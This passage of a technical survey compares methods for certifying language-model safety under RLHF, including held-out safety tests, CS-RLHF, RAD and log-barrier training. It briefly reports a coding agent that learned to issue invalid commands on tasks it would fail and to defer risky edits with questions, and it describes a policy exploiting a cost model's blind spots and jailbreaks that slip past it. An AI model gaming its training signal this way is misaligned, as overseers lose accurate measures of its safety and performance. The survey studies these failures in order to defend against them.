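
$$\lambda\left(1 + K(\delta)\,\frac{C(x,y)-\mu}{\sigma}\right).$$

With $K(\delta) = 0.5$, the penalty is twice the usual size for a response whose harm is two standard deviations above the average, and zero for a response two standard deviations below it. Training therefore gives extra weight to the most harmful responses, even though the test covers only average harm.

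The proof of the guarantee is the same as for any held-out test. It treats the cost model as fixed, so developers must also keep the held-out prompts out of the cost model's training. The $t$ bound should be accurate with 4,000 prompts unless a few responses have extreme costs. Chittepu and colleagues also describe a version that uses Hoeffding's inequality, which requires a known range of costs, but Bradley–Terry scores have no natural limits.

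The safety test in the published algorithm is wrong whenever the limit $\tau$ isn't zero. The algorithm defines harm as $g = \mathbb{E}[C] - \tau$, but the test computes the upper bound from the raw costs and compares it with zero, without subtracting $\tau$. If the limit is −9 and a candidate's average cost is −5, the candidate exceeds the limit by 4 but would still pass the test as printed. Subtracting $\tau$ from every cost, or comparing the bound with $\tau$, fixes the problem.

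### The HC-RLHF experiments

Chittepu and colleagues trained three small language models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B, with both HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF, using the same reward and cost models. The cost model classified between 97% and 99% of HC-RLHF's responses as safe. When both methods gave safe responses, the reward model scored HC-RLHF's higher in 70.2% of cases for LLaMA3.2-3B and 92.2% for Qwen2.5-3B.

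A separate language model, GPT-4o-mini, also rated overall quality on a set of safety-related prompts, then helpfulness and harmlessness on 100 unseen prompts.

| Model and criterion | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.2-3B, overall | 28% | 55% | 17% |
| LLaMA3.2-3B, helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| LLaMA3.2-3B, harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, overall | 35% | 45% | 20% |
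| Qwen2.5-3B, helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% |

HC-RLHF did better than Safe RLHF in every comparison, but the evidence on harmlessness is modest. If the two methods were equally harmless, a result at least as lopsided as 46 to 29 would occur about 6% of the time, and one at least as lopsided as 49 to 33 about 10% of the time. The helpfulness results are stronger but harder to explain, because a stricter limit can't raise the best achievable value of the training objective. The gain may instead come from the training algorithm, since HC-RLHF used a variant of REINFORCE and the original Safe RLHF used PPO, or from luck, since the comparison covers one trained model per method. The held-out test can't have improved these models, because it only accepts or rejects them.

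To check the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues ran HC-RLHF 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B, with a cost limit of zero and $\delta = 0.1$. Each run used 1,000 prompts resampled from a larger dataset. They then measured each returned model's average cost on a large held-out dataset, and none of the 30 models exceeded the limit.

The trials weren't fully independent, because the runs resampled the same data and shared a cost model. Even if they had been, this result would only rule out failure rates above 9.5% at 95% confidence, just below the permitted 10%. More importantly, all 30 candidates passed the safety test, so the results would have been identical without it. They show that the pessimistic training constraint works, which is unsurprising because it requires a much larger margin than the test does. Even with only 100 held-out prompts, the test would require a margin of 0.13 standard deviations.

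A more informative experiment would use models slightly over the limit. Developers could freeze one such model, run the test on many fresh samples of prompts, and count how often the model passes. If the test is valid at $\delta = 0.1$, the model would pass at most 10% of the time. This requires no further training, so developers could repeat the test hundreds of times.

In another experiment, Chittepu and colleagues trained LLaMA3.2-3B on 72,000 examples, used 4,000 more for the test, and tried five limits. Safe RLHF's model met limits of 0, −4 and −7 but exceeded limits of −9 and −12. HC-RLHF's model met all five. They did only one run at each limit, which they acknowledge is too few to estimate a failure rate.

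This pattern is expected because Safe RLHF's training target is the limit itself, so a small error can put a model on the wrong side, while HC-RLHF's target is well below the limit. A fairer comparison would give Safe RLHF the same safety margin or apply the held-out test to its models. A correct version of the test would have rejected each of the two infeasible models with a probability of about 90% or more, a protection that Safe RLHF lacks.

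### The learned cost model as a weak point

HC-RLHF's certificate covers the average score from the cost model, which doesn't establish whether people would consider the responses harmless. The first difficulty is that the limit has no fixed meaning, because Chittepu and colleagues trained the cost model on comparisons alone, without the safety labels that Safe RLHF uses to set the zero point. Adding 10 to all the model's scores would not change its predictions about which response is more harmful, but it could turn a pass into "no solution found" (NSF).

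Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, that the SFT version of Qwen2.5-3B had an average cost of about zero before any safety training. The paper's cost model classified only 55% of that model's responses as safe. On such a scale, a certificate at $\tau = 0$ mostly means that the new model is no worse on average than the one it started from. HC-RLHF's models did much better than the certificate required.

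Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that Safe RLHF's labels don't solve the problem either. When both responses in a pair are harmless, training still gives one a higher cost, and enough such comparisons might push that cost above zero. They point out that $k$ responses to a prompt produce $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons but only $k$ labels, so the comparisons would outweigh the labels.

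This argument doesn't fit the loss that Dai and colleagues published, which includes the labels of both responses with each comparison. Five responses therefore produce 10 comparison terms and 20 label terms. If the highest-scoring safe response had a score above zero, each comparison with a less harmful response would push that score up with a gradient of at most one half, while the matching label term would push it down with a gradient of more than one half. The score would therefore fall below zero, provided that the annotations are consistent and the cost model is flexible enough.

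Pandit and colleagues trained their own cost model on 2,500 responses labeled only as safe or unsafe, then compared it and Safe RLHF's cost model with expert judgments on 1,000 prompts. Safe RLHF's cost model classified 94 of the responses from Safe RLHF's language model as safe, while the new cost model classified 786 as safe. The experts agreed with the new model on 714 of those 786. The older cost model often penalized alarming words, such as "dangerous" and "unethical" in a response that refused to help with hacking. Dai and colleagues had measured 85.8% accuracy for their combined cost model on their own test data, so a cost model's accuracy can depend heavily on the prompts.

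A cost model that mistakes harmful responses for safe ones makes a certificate misleading, whereas the opposite mistake only makes it harder to get. On the responses of Pandit and colleagues' own language model, their cost model classified 898 of 1,000 as safe, and the experts considered 56 of these unsafe. The true rate of unsafe responses would be 15.8% if the experts had also considered all the other 102 unsafe, and 5.6% if they had considered none of those unsafe. A held-out test with this cost model would measure a rate of 10.2% and report an upper bound of about 12% at $\delta = 0.05$. More prompts would bring the bound closer to 10.2%, but would not reduce the much larger uncertainty from the cost model's mistakes.

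Training can make those mistakes more common. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* explains that a learned reward can be accurate on its training data and still lead to a bad policy, because optimization moves the policy toward situations that those data barely cover. The same applies to a learned cost. Suppose a cost model gives low scores to dangerous instructions phrased as legal advice. Its overall accuracy is still high because that style is rare in the annotators' data. But a language model that adopts the style earns reward for helpfulness while its cost scores stay low, so it may soon use the style often. The held-out test uses the same cost model, so it would miss all of these responses.

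If people judge the responses in the final test, training can't exploit a cost model's errors to pass it. For a yes-or-no harm at $\delta = 0.10$, annotators would have to find no harmful response among 230 responses to randomly chosen held-out prompts to certify a rate of at most 1%, or none among 45 to certify a rate of at most 5%. The certified rate depends on what the annotators consider harmful, and they don't always agree.

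Changing the judge doesn't help if the prompts in use differ from those in the test. HC-RLHF's guarantee assumes the same mix of prompts in both, and Chittepu and colleagues note that users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection. Pandit and colleagues tested Safe RLHF on 120 jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests as, for example, fiction or role-play, and their cost model classified 98 of the responses as unsafe. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2% of ordinary prompts and 80% of jailbreaks. If jailbreaks rise from 1% to 10% of all prompts, its overall rate of harmful answers rises from 2.8% to 9.8%.

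### POSTPI and the unobserved reward

HC-RLHF treats the learned cost as the quantity to certify. Tse, Thomas and Niekum (2025), in *High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback*, aim for a guarantee about the true reward, which nobody observes. Their algorithm is called POSTPI, short for Policy Optimization and Safety Test for Policy Improvement. The user supplies a dataset of preferences, an initial policy $\pi_{\text{init}}$ and a failure probability, and the guarantee is

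$$\Pr\big(J_{r^*}(a(D)) < J_{r^*}(\pi_{\text{init}})\big) \le \delta,$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward. Thomas and colleagues offered a guarantee of this form in High Confidence Policy Improvement, but their algorithm needs the actual reward of every recorded episode. POSTPI needs only comparisons.

Unlike a reward, a comparison shows only which of two outcomes is better, not by how much. Suppose a new policy improves nine outcomes in ten by 1 unit of reward and worsens the tenth by 20. People would prefer the new outcome 90% of the time, yet the average reward would fall by 1.1. Any guarantee about average reward that is based on comparisons must therefore assume some link between the size of a difference and the choices people make. Under the Bradley–Terry model, for example, people choose more consistently when the difference is larger. If real choices don't follow the assumed link, the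 guarantee can fail however large the dataset is.

Tse and colleagues prove their guarantee and report that POSTPI reliably met it in Safety Gymnasium. These simulated robot tasks suit the test because each has a known reward that experimenters can hide from the algorithm and later use to score the policy. The results are weaker evidence about language models, where annotators disagree roughly a third of the time and no true reward is available. The guarantee is also relative to the initial policy, so if that policy is harmful, POSTPI can return one that is just as harmful.

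### What "certifiable" means in CS-RLHF

Pandit and colleagues call their method Certifiable Safe RLHF, or CS-RLHF, but it has neither a failure probability nor a held-out test. The name refers to a theorem about penalties. Instead of adjusting a Lagrange multiplier, CS-RLHF keeps the penalty weight $\lambda$ fixed and applies it only to the average cost above the limit:

$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi) - \lambda \max\big(0,\; J_c(\pi)-d\big).$$

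Here $d$ is the cost limit. Unlike under an ordinary penalty, a policy within the limit pays nothing.

The theorem says that the best policy for this objective exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$ if $\lambda \ge R_{\max}/\epsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $\epsilon$ is an amount of cost. The reasoning is short. The best feasible policy pays no penalty, so another policy can beat it only if the extra reward is at least as large as the penalty. With rewards between 0 and 10, a weight of 1,000 keeps the excess to 0.01. (Pandit and colleagues also allow negative rewards down to $-R_{\max}$. The extra reward can then be twice as large, so the weight has to be twice what the theorem states.)

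The theorem applies only to a policy that solves the optimization problem exactly, and training a neural network on sampled responses does not guarantee an exact solution. Pandit and colleagues also chose a moderate weight by experiment, without calculating $R_{\max}$, so the theorem's condition may not have held. They state that their objective enforces safety "in expectation (not per-sample)".

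On 1,172 prompts, human judges found CS-RLHF's response less harmful than Safe RLHF's 677 times and more harmful 455 times, with 40 ties. CS-RLHF also did better on helpfulness, by 602 to 503. On the 120 jailbreak prompts, 14 of CS-RLHF's responses were rated unsafe, compared with 98 of Safe RLHF's, although the ratings came from CS-RLHF's own cost model.

A developer could add a real certificate by running a held-out test on the finished model. CS-RLHF's costs always lie between 0 and 1, so the test could use Hoeffding's inequality. With 4,000 prompts and $\delta = 0.1$, the margin of error would be 0.017. The certificate would still depend on how accurately the cost model scores responses.

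### Beyond the average cost

An average can hide a few very harmful responses, so Chittepu and colleagues' 2026 paper replaces the limit on average cost with a comparison of whole distributions. Their method, RAD (Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance), ranks the costs of the new model and the SFT model from lowest to highest and compares them rank by rank. If $Q_{\text{SFT}}(q)$ and $Q_\pi(q)$ are the costs below which a fraction $q$ of each model's responses fall, the constraint is

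$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(0,\; Q_{\text{SFT}}(q)-Q_\pi(q)\big)\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa.$$

The weights $w(q)$ determine how much each part of the distribution counts. Putting all the weight on the highest ranks corresponds to conditional value at risk (CVaR).

The constraint counts only the ranks where the new model improves and ignores those where it gets worse. Suppose $\kappa = 10$, all ranks have equal weight, and the new model lowers the cost by 12 in the best 90% of ranks but raises it by 100 in the worst 10%. The total improvement is 10.8, so the model meets the constraint, even though its worst responses are far more harmful than before. With CVaR weights on the worst 10%, it would fail. Chittepu and colleagues prove the full reduction in risk only for the case where no rank gets worse. They report that deteriorations typically approached zero by the end of training.

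RAD was tested on Qwen2.5-3B, with three training runs per version. The cost model rated 97% of responses safe with CVaR weights, 93% with Safe RLHF and 92% with equal weights, so comparing whole distributions with equal weights did not improve on Safe RLHF. GPT-4o-mini then compared the models on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that neither the language models nor the cost model had seen in training. It chose the CVaR version over Safe RLHF in 28.6% of cases and Safe RLHF in 24.9%, a difference well within the variation between runs. Two other versions that emphasize the higher ranks had clearer leads. RAD has no failure probability either, but a held-out test could certify CVaR for the finished model.

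Another approach leaves the language model unchanged and chooses among its responses. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) generate several responses to each prompt and return the one with the highest value of $r(x,y) - \lambda C(x,y)$, where $r$ is the reward and $C$ is the cost. They use a small set of calibration prompts to find the $\lambda$ at which the average cost meets the limit. A binary search can find it because the average cost never rises as $\lambda$ increases. They prove a bound on the error in $\lambda$ for a finite calibration set, but they describe the resulting limit on cost as soft and warn that the calibration may be less accurate if users' prompts differ from the calibration prompts.

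This method would be easy to combine with a stricter test because it has only one number to choose, $\lambda$. A developer could generate and score responses to a set of held-out prompts once, then use fixed-sequence testing from Learn then Test, starting with the largest $\lambda$, which gives the most cautious choices. Testing another value would only require choosing again among the scored responses.

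## Protection during training compared with a certificate before deployment

HC-RLHF does not constrain the models produced before its test. Every intermediate model can exceed the cost limit without invalidating the final model's certificate. The argument for protecting the whole training run is that people may also interact with those intermediate models. Objections are that most training happens where nobody can get hurt, and that the protection requires a lot of data and rests on assumptions that are hard to check.

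### One bound or two thousand

A held-out test checks one fixed policy, so a single bound can use the whole failure probability $\delta$. An algorithm that updates its policy $T$ times needs $T$ bounds, and each policy depends on data from earlier updates. Suppose that every update uses fresh data, and that its bound fails with probability at most $\delta/T$ whatever happened before. Then

$$\Pr(\text{any of the } T \text{ bounds fails}) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\delta}{T} = \delta.$$

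The updates don't have to be independent for this to hold.

Dividing $\delta$ among many policies has a fairly small effect on how much data each one needs. In the clinic example, a policy with 6% bad days and a limit of 10% needed 937 days of data to pass under Hoeffding's inequality at $\delta = 0.05$. If 2,000 policies share that 5%, each gets 0.000025 and needs 3,312 days, about 3.5 times as many. The number of policies has a larger effect on the total, because each policy needs its own data, and 2,000 of them need 6.6 million days.

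The timing of the bounds is a bigger obstacle than their number. A developer can test a finished language model in private, but training-time safety requires a bound on each policy before anyone runs it, when it has produced no data. The bound has to come from earlier policies' data and an assumption about how cost changes from one policy to the next. Vignola and colleagues write that no policy can be certified as safe without structural assumptions about the environment.

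The mixtures in Ni and Kamgarpour's meta-learning method illustrate how such a bound can work. A mixture's expected cost is a weighted average of the costs of its parts. Suppose the safe insulin policy has 4% bad days, and data show that using the new policy on 6% of days and the safe policy on the rest gives at most 5.3% bad days. The new policy alone then has at most 25.7% bad days, so its share can rise to 27% of days without the mixture exceeding the 10% limit. Data from the new mixture give a tighter bound, which allows a larger share. Most policy updates aren't mixtures, so most algorithms need a stronger assumption, such as a limit on how sharply cost can vary.

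### A log barrier built from human judgments

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies this requirement to language models. Its algorithm, ZO-LBPG (Zeroth-Order Log-Barrier Policy Gradient), learns directly from people's judgments, without a learned cost model that training could exploit. Every policy it runs has to be feasible, including the slightly altered policies it tries only to choose the direction of the next update.

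Let $\alpha_i(\theta)$ be the margin of constraint $i$, the amount by which the expected harmlessness of the policy with parameters $\theta$ exceeds a required minimum. With $m$ constraints, ZO-LBPG maximizes

$$J_r(\theta) + \eta\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\alpha_i(\theta),$$

where $\eta$ is a small positive constant. The second term is a log barrier like ActSafe's, and it falls without limit as a margin approaches zero. In the gradient,

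$$\nabla J_r(\theta) + \sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\eta}{\alpha_i(\theta)}\nabla\alpha_i(\theta),$$

the factor $\eta/\alpha_i$ has the same role as a Lagrange multiplier. At $\eta = 0.05$ it is 0.1 when the margin is 0.5, and 5 when the margin is 0.01. It depends only on the current margin, so it can't lag behind the way a multiplier built from past violations does.

ZO-LBPG has no direct measurements of the margins, so it estimates them. It generates responses, and several evaluators judge whether each one is harmless enough. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if 60% say yes, the response is $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$ above the minimum. The algorithm averages these values over many responses and subtracts a margin of error. If the average is 0.20 and the margin of error is 0.05, it uses 0.15. Using this lower bound instead of the average makes the factor $\eta/\alpha_i$ larger, so errors in the estimate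 tend to push the policy away from the limit.

To estimate the gradients, ZO-LBPG changes the parameters slightly in a random direction. Evaluators then compare the altered policy's response with the original's. Both policies use the same random numbers, so their responses are identical until the parameter change affects them. Each pair of responses has its own random direction. Earlier methods used one direction per update, which gives the right gradient on average, but a single estimate can be far off, and safety depends on every update.

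The last part is a cap on the step. Suppose a margin $\alpha$ changes at a rate of at most $\beta$ in the direction of the update, and the curvature is at most $M$. Moving the parameters a distance $s$ can then reduce the margin by at most $\beta s + Ms^2/2$. ZO-LBPG keeps

$$s \le \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{M\alpha}+2\beta},$$

which ensures that no update uses up more than half of a margin. With $M = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 0.2 allows a step of 0.39, and a margin of 0.02 allows only 0.067.

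Repeatedly halving a margin would still bring it close to zero, so the proof also assumes that, near the limit, some direction always improves all the small margins at once. The barrier then pushes the policy back before any margin falls below a fixed minimum. Chen and colleagues prove that all policies during training are feasible with probability at least $1 - T\delta$, where $T$ is the number of updates and $\delta$ is the failure probability of one update. Keeping the overall failure probability to 5% therefore requires $\delta = 0.05/T$. Each update divides its $\delta$ among the estimates it needs to be accurate. With three constraints, there are seven of these (three margins, three harmlessness gradients and one reward gradient).

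### What the experiments found

*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026) presents the comparison method. Like ZO-LBPG, it learns from human judgments without a reward model, but it uses a Lagrange multiplier and aims to meet the constraints only on average over training. It assumes that a policy strictly within the limits exists but doesn't need to be given one, whereas ZO-LBPG has to start from such a policy.

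Chen and colleagues first tested the methods on an artificial problem with six states, three actions and three constraints. They ran each method ten times for 2,000 updates, under both low noise (64 simulated evaluators per question) and high noise (8 evaluators and fewer responses). They then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter language model, three times for 300 updates with one constraint.

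| Experiment | Method | Infeasible policies | Smallest margin | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, low noise | ZO-LBPG | 0% | +0.081 | 4.73 |
| | Primal-dual | 66.6% | −0.118 | 5.23 |
| Artificial, high noise | ZO-LBPG | 0% | +0.127 | 4.38 |
| | Primal-dual | 68.9% | −0.179 | 5.13 |
| Language model | ZO-LBPG | 0% | +0.025 | 2.74 |
| | Primal-dual | 43.5% | −0.512 | 2.94 |

On the artificial problem, the starting policy earned 3.87 and the best feasible policy 5.31. ZO-LBPG achieved about 60% of the possible improvement with low noise and 35% with high noise, while the primal-dual method achieved 94% and 87%. Little of ZO-LBPG's shortfall comes from the barrier itself. For this kind of policy, a fully optimized barrier objective loses at most $m\eta = 0.15$, but ZO-LBPG ended 0.58 below the best feasible policy even with low noise. Most of that gap comes from small, cautious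 steps based on uncertain estimates, and doubling the number of comparisons reduced the gap to 0.48.

For the language model, the last column shows average helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 5, which started at 2.39. Training for helpfulness alone raised it to 3.52 but brought the margin to about −0.9 within 60 updates.

These results are good evidence that the barrier prevents the violations that the primal-dual method causes, but weaker evidence about language models in general. Chen and colleagues froze the model and trained only eight parameters, which control small adjustments to two of its 36 layers. They also used a reward model and a cost model from the Safe RLHF project, rather than people, for all the judgments. The smallest margin, +0.025, is only half a standard error above zero, so that policy may have been slightly infeasible, although the lowest of 900 noisy estimates is more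 likely to be too low than too high.

The theorem doesn't cover these runs. They used $\delta = 0.05$ for each of 2,000 updates and $\delta = 0.1$ for each of 300, so $T\delta$ was 100 and 30, and the guaranteed probability, $1 - T\delta$, is negative. This would be easy to fix, because an overall failure probability of 5% on the artificial problem would make the margins of error only about 50% wider. The theorem's other requirements are much harder to meet. Even with the most favorable constants for the language-model experiment, they would require more than $10^{17}$ responses per update to estimate the margin. Chen and colleagues used 1,024 and calculated the margins of error from the spread of the sample.

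### The price in data

Ni and Kamgarpour (2023), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, had already analyzed a log barrier for agents that observe their rewards and costs. Their algorithm needs on the order of $\zeta^{-6}$ samples to get within about $\zeta$ of the best reward. A comparable primal-dual method needs on the order of $\zeta^{-4}$, but its violations only average out to zero. Ignoring constants, keeping every policy feasible therefore multiplies the number of samples by $\zeta^{-2}$, or 100 at $\zeta = 0.1$. Both sample counts are upper bounds, so a better algorithm or a better proof might reduce the difference.

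Learning from human judgments adds to this. For a policy with $p$ parameters, ZO-LBPG needs on the order of

$$\zeta^{-6} + p^3\zeta^{-5} \ \text{ episodes} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \zeta^{-8} + p^5\zeta^{-7} \ \text{ human judgments},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Halving $\zeta$ multiplies the first term for judgments by 256. The term with $p^5$ is the reason for training only eight parameters. With a million, it would be about $3\times10^{25}$ times larger.

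Each update of the language model in the experiment used 524,288 judgments, so one run of 300 updates used 157 million. A simulator can supply that many, but paid annotators can't. A held-out test with human judges needs far fewer, since 230 harmless responses in a row are enough to certify a 1% limit at $\delta = 0.10$.

### What a fair comparison would need

Chen and colleagues didn't run a held-out test on either method, so the experiments don't show which approach is better for someone who cares only about the final model. The primal-dual method might well be better, since its feasible policies had an average helpfulness of 2.86, compared with 2.74 for ZO-LBPG. A developer could test one of the primal-dual policies on fresh prompts and deploy it only if it passed.

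The primal-dual method also aimed exactly at the limit, and Chen and colleagues chose its step sizes to bring the average margin as close to zero as possible. On the artificial problem, the required harmlessness was 3 and the worst policy fell short by only 0.179. Training toward 3.2 might have prevented most of the violations but reduced the reward somewhat.

A fair three-way comparison would include ZO-LBPG, a primal-dual method aimed at a stricter limit, and a method like HC-RLHF that trains toward a stricter limit and then tests the result. All three would start from the same policy and use the same number of judgments, including those used for the test. The comparison would measure how often the policies used in training were infeasible and by how much, how often each method returned an infeasible policy, and how helpful the deployed model was. If a method returned No Solution Found,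 the starting model would count as the deployed model. Giving the same held-out test to the final policies of the first two methods would separate the effect of the training from the effect of the test.

The comparison would also need more runs. To show with 95% confidence that its failure probability is at most 5%, a method has to complete 59 independent runs without a failure. Each language-model run took about ten hours on one GPU, so 59 runs would take about 590 GPU-hours, which is feasible.

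### When each guarantee matters

| Approach | What the probability covers | Main assumptions | Is training protected? | Can it refuse to return a policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out safety test | The algorithm returns an infeasible policy | Independent test episodes from deployment conditions, not used to choose the candidate; for logged data, also the baseline's action probabilities | No | Yes |
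| Constrained training | Usually nothing; it limits average cost | Accurate cost estimates, successful optimization, and the existence of a feasible policy | No | No |
| Chance and CVaR constraints | An episode goes wrong; CVaR limits the average cost of the worst episodes | Enough episodes to estimate rare outcomes | Usually not | No |
| Safe exploration | Any policy run during training is infeasible | A safe starting policy and a known limit on how sharply the cost or environment can vary | Yes | Not usually, but it can keep using the starting policy |
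| Cautious offline learning | The new policy is worse than the baseline by more than a set amount | Usually a finite set of states that captures everything relevant, and enough baseline data | It runs no new policies | It keeps the baseline where data are scarce; some versions can refuse |

If an agent learns in a simulator, its mistakes harm nobody, and protecting the whole run only slows learning down. The same is true of most language-model training, where a reward model and a cost model score the responses and nobody reads them. In both cases, a held-out test is the better choice because the policy only has to be safe once it is deployed.

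An agent that learns on patients needs safe exploration or close supervision, even though a guarantee during training is harder to verify than a certificate before deployment. Training on live human feedback needs less protection, but evaluators read responses from every intermediate model, which is one reason to keep those models within the harm limit. ZO-LBPG limits only average harm, so evaluators will still see some harmful responses.

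Chen and colleagues also point out that developers may deploy intermediate models. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, already does this. It releases new versions of its autocomplete model to users throughout the day and trains on which suggestions they accept. The company says this is unusual, since most other developers train on fixed datasets or use paid labelers and release a new model every few months. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes the same approach for Cursor's coding agent, with a new version as often as every five hours.

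Each new version of the agent must pass evaluations before release, but some problems still reached users. The training process originally discarded examples with invalid commands, so the agent learned to issue an invalid command on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions. Jackson and colleagues fixed both problems by changing how they scored the agent's behavior.

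When every version goes to users, each one needs the same protection as a final policy. Releasing a version every five hours means about 1,750 a year. If all of them were infeasible and each had a separate test at $\delta = 0.05$, about 88 could pass. Dividing 5% among all the tests would limit the total risk for the year to 5%. Each test would then need about 3.5 times as much data, which is not much for a company with many users.

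Some projects have no safe policy to start from. Annotators judged 53% of the original Alpaca-7B's responses harmful, so under a strict limit ZO-LBPG couldn't start from that model. A developer can instead use a primal-dual method to improve an unsafe model in private, then run a held-out test on the result. If the model fails, the developer still has no safe model but hasn't exposed the public to an unsafe one.

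### Testing every policy before it runs

The simplest way to combine the two approaches is to explore safely and then test the final policy on fresh data. Suppose a clinic does this with $\delta = 0.05$ for both the exploration and the test. If the exploration algorithm assumed too small a slope, its guarantee fails, but the test still limits the chance of returning an infeasible policy to 5%. Only the exploration algorithm protects the patients who supply the test data.

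A more ambitious combination tests every policy before it runs. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) does this with an algorithm called Dejavu, which trains each candidate in a simulator, where violations are harmless. Dejavu then uses importance sampling to estimate the candidate's cost from real episodes that the current safe policy produced. If the upper bound on that cost is within the limit, the candidate replaces the current policy and produces the data for the next test. A poor simulator leads to more failed tests but doesn't weaken the guarantee.

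The number of tests has no limit, so Dejavu can't divide its failure probability evenly. In the simplest schedule, the first test gets half of the total, the next a sixth, then a twelfth, and so on:

$$\frac12+\frac16+\frac1{12}+\dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\frac{1}{(k+1)(k+2)} = 1.$$

With a total of 7.5%, the first three tests would get 3.75%, 1.25% and 0.625%. Later tests would soon get almost nothing, so Dejavu passes a test's share on to later tests whenever a candidate succeeds. If that candidate was safe, the test made no error and its share is still available. If it was unsafe, the run has already failed, and another error doesn't change that. During a long series of successes, the share for each test approaches 4.8% instead of zero.

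After a failed test, Dejavu reuses the same real episodes for the next candidate. This reuse is valid because Dejavu sets the shares before collecting the data and trains the candidates only in the simulator, without using the test results. Its bound, like that of the betting test for the clinic, is valid at every sample size, so Dejavu can check a candidate repeatedly as data arrive.

Tangri and Calliess compared four methods on two simulated robot tasks and a small grid world, with 20 runs each. In every task, the "real" environment differed from the one used for training. CPO, which learned directly in the real environment, received the most reward but often exceeded the safety limit. High Confidence Policy Improvement stayed safe but hardly improved the policy. SPiDR trains in simulation with a penalty for uncertainty and deploys the policy without a test. It was also safe, but only after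 its penalty was tuned for each real environment. Dejavu kept violations within its permitted rate of 10% (7.5% for the tests and 2.5% for the starting policy) and received more reward than the other two safe methods.

The comparison is less favorable to Dejavu than it looks. High Confidence Policy Improvement had no simulator and created each candidate with a single CPO update from 64 episodes, while Dejavu had about 4 million simulated steps per candidate. The difference in reward may come mostly from the candidates rather than the tests. Twenty runs are also too few to confirm a 10% failure rate, since even zero failures would be compatible with a true rate of 14%.

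Dejavu's guarantee also depends on importance weights staying below a cap of about 2.7, because cutting off larger weights lowers the estimated cost. In the HalfCheetah task, where a two-legged robot has to run without exceeding a speed limit, the capped weights kept only 80% of their total on average. If that loss was even across time steps, the true cost could exceed the estimate by as much as 20, while the limit was 5. The real error was probably much smaller, because the weights drift over an episode and discounting gives later steps less influence. Separate evaluations of the deployed policies also found few violations. But the theorem holds only if the cap never takes effect, so it doesn't apply to that task.
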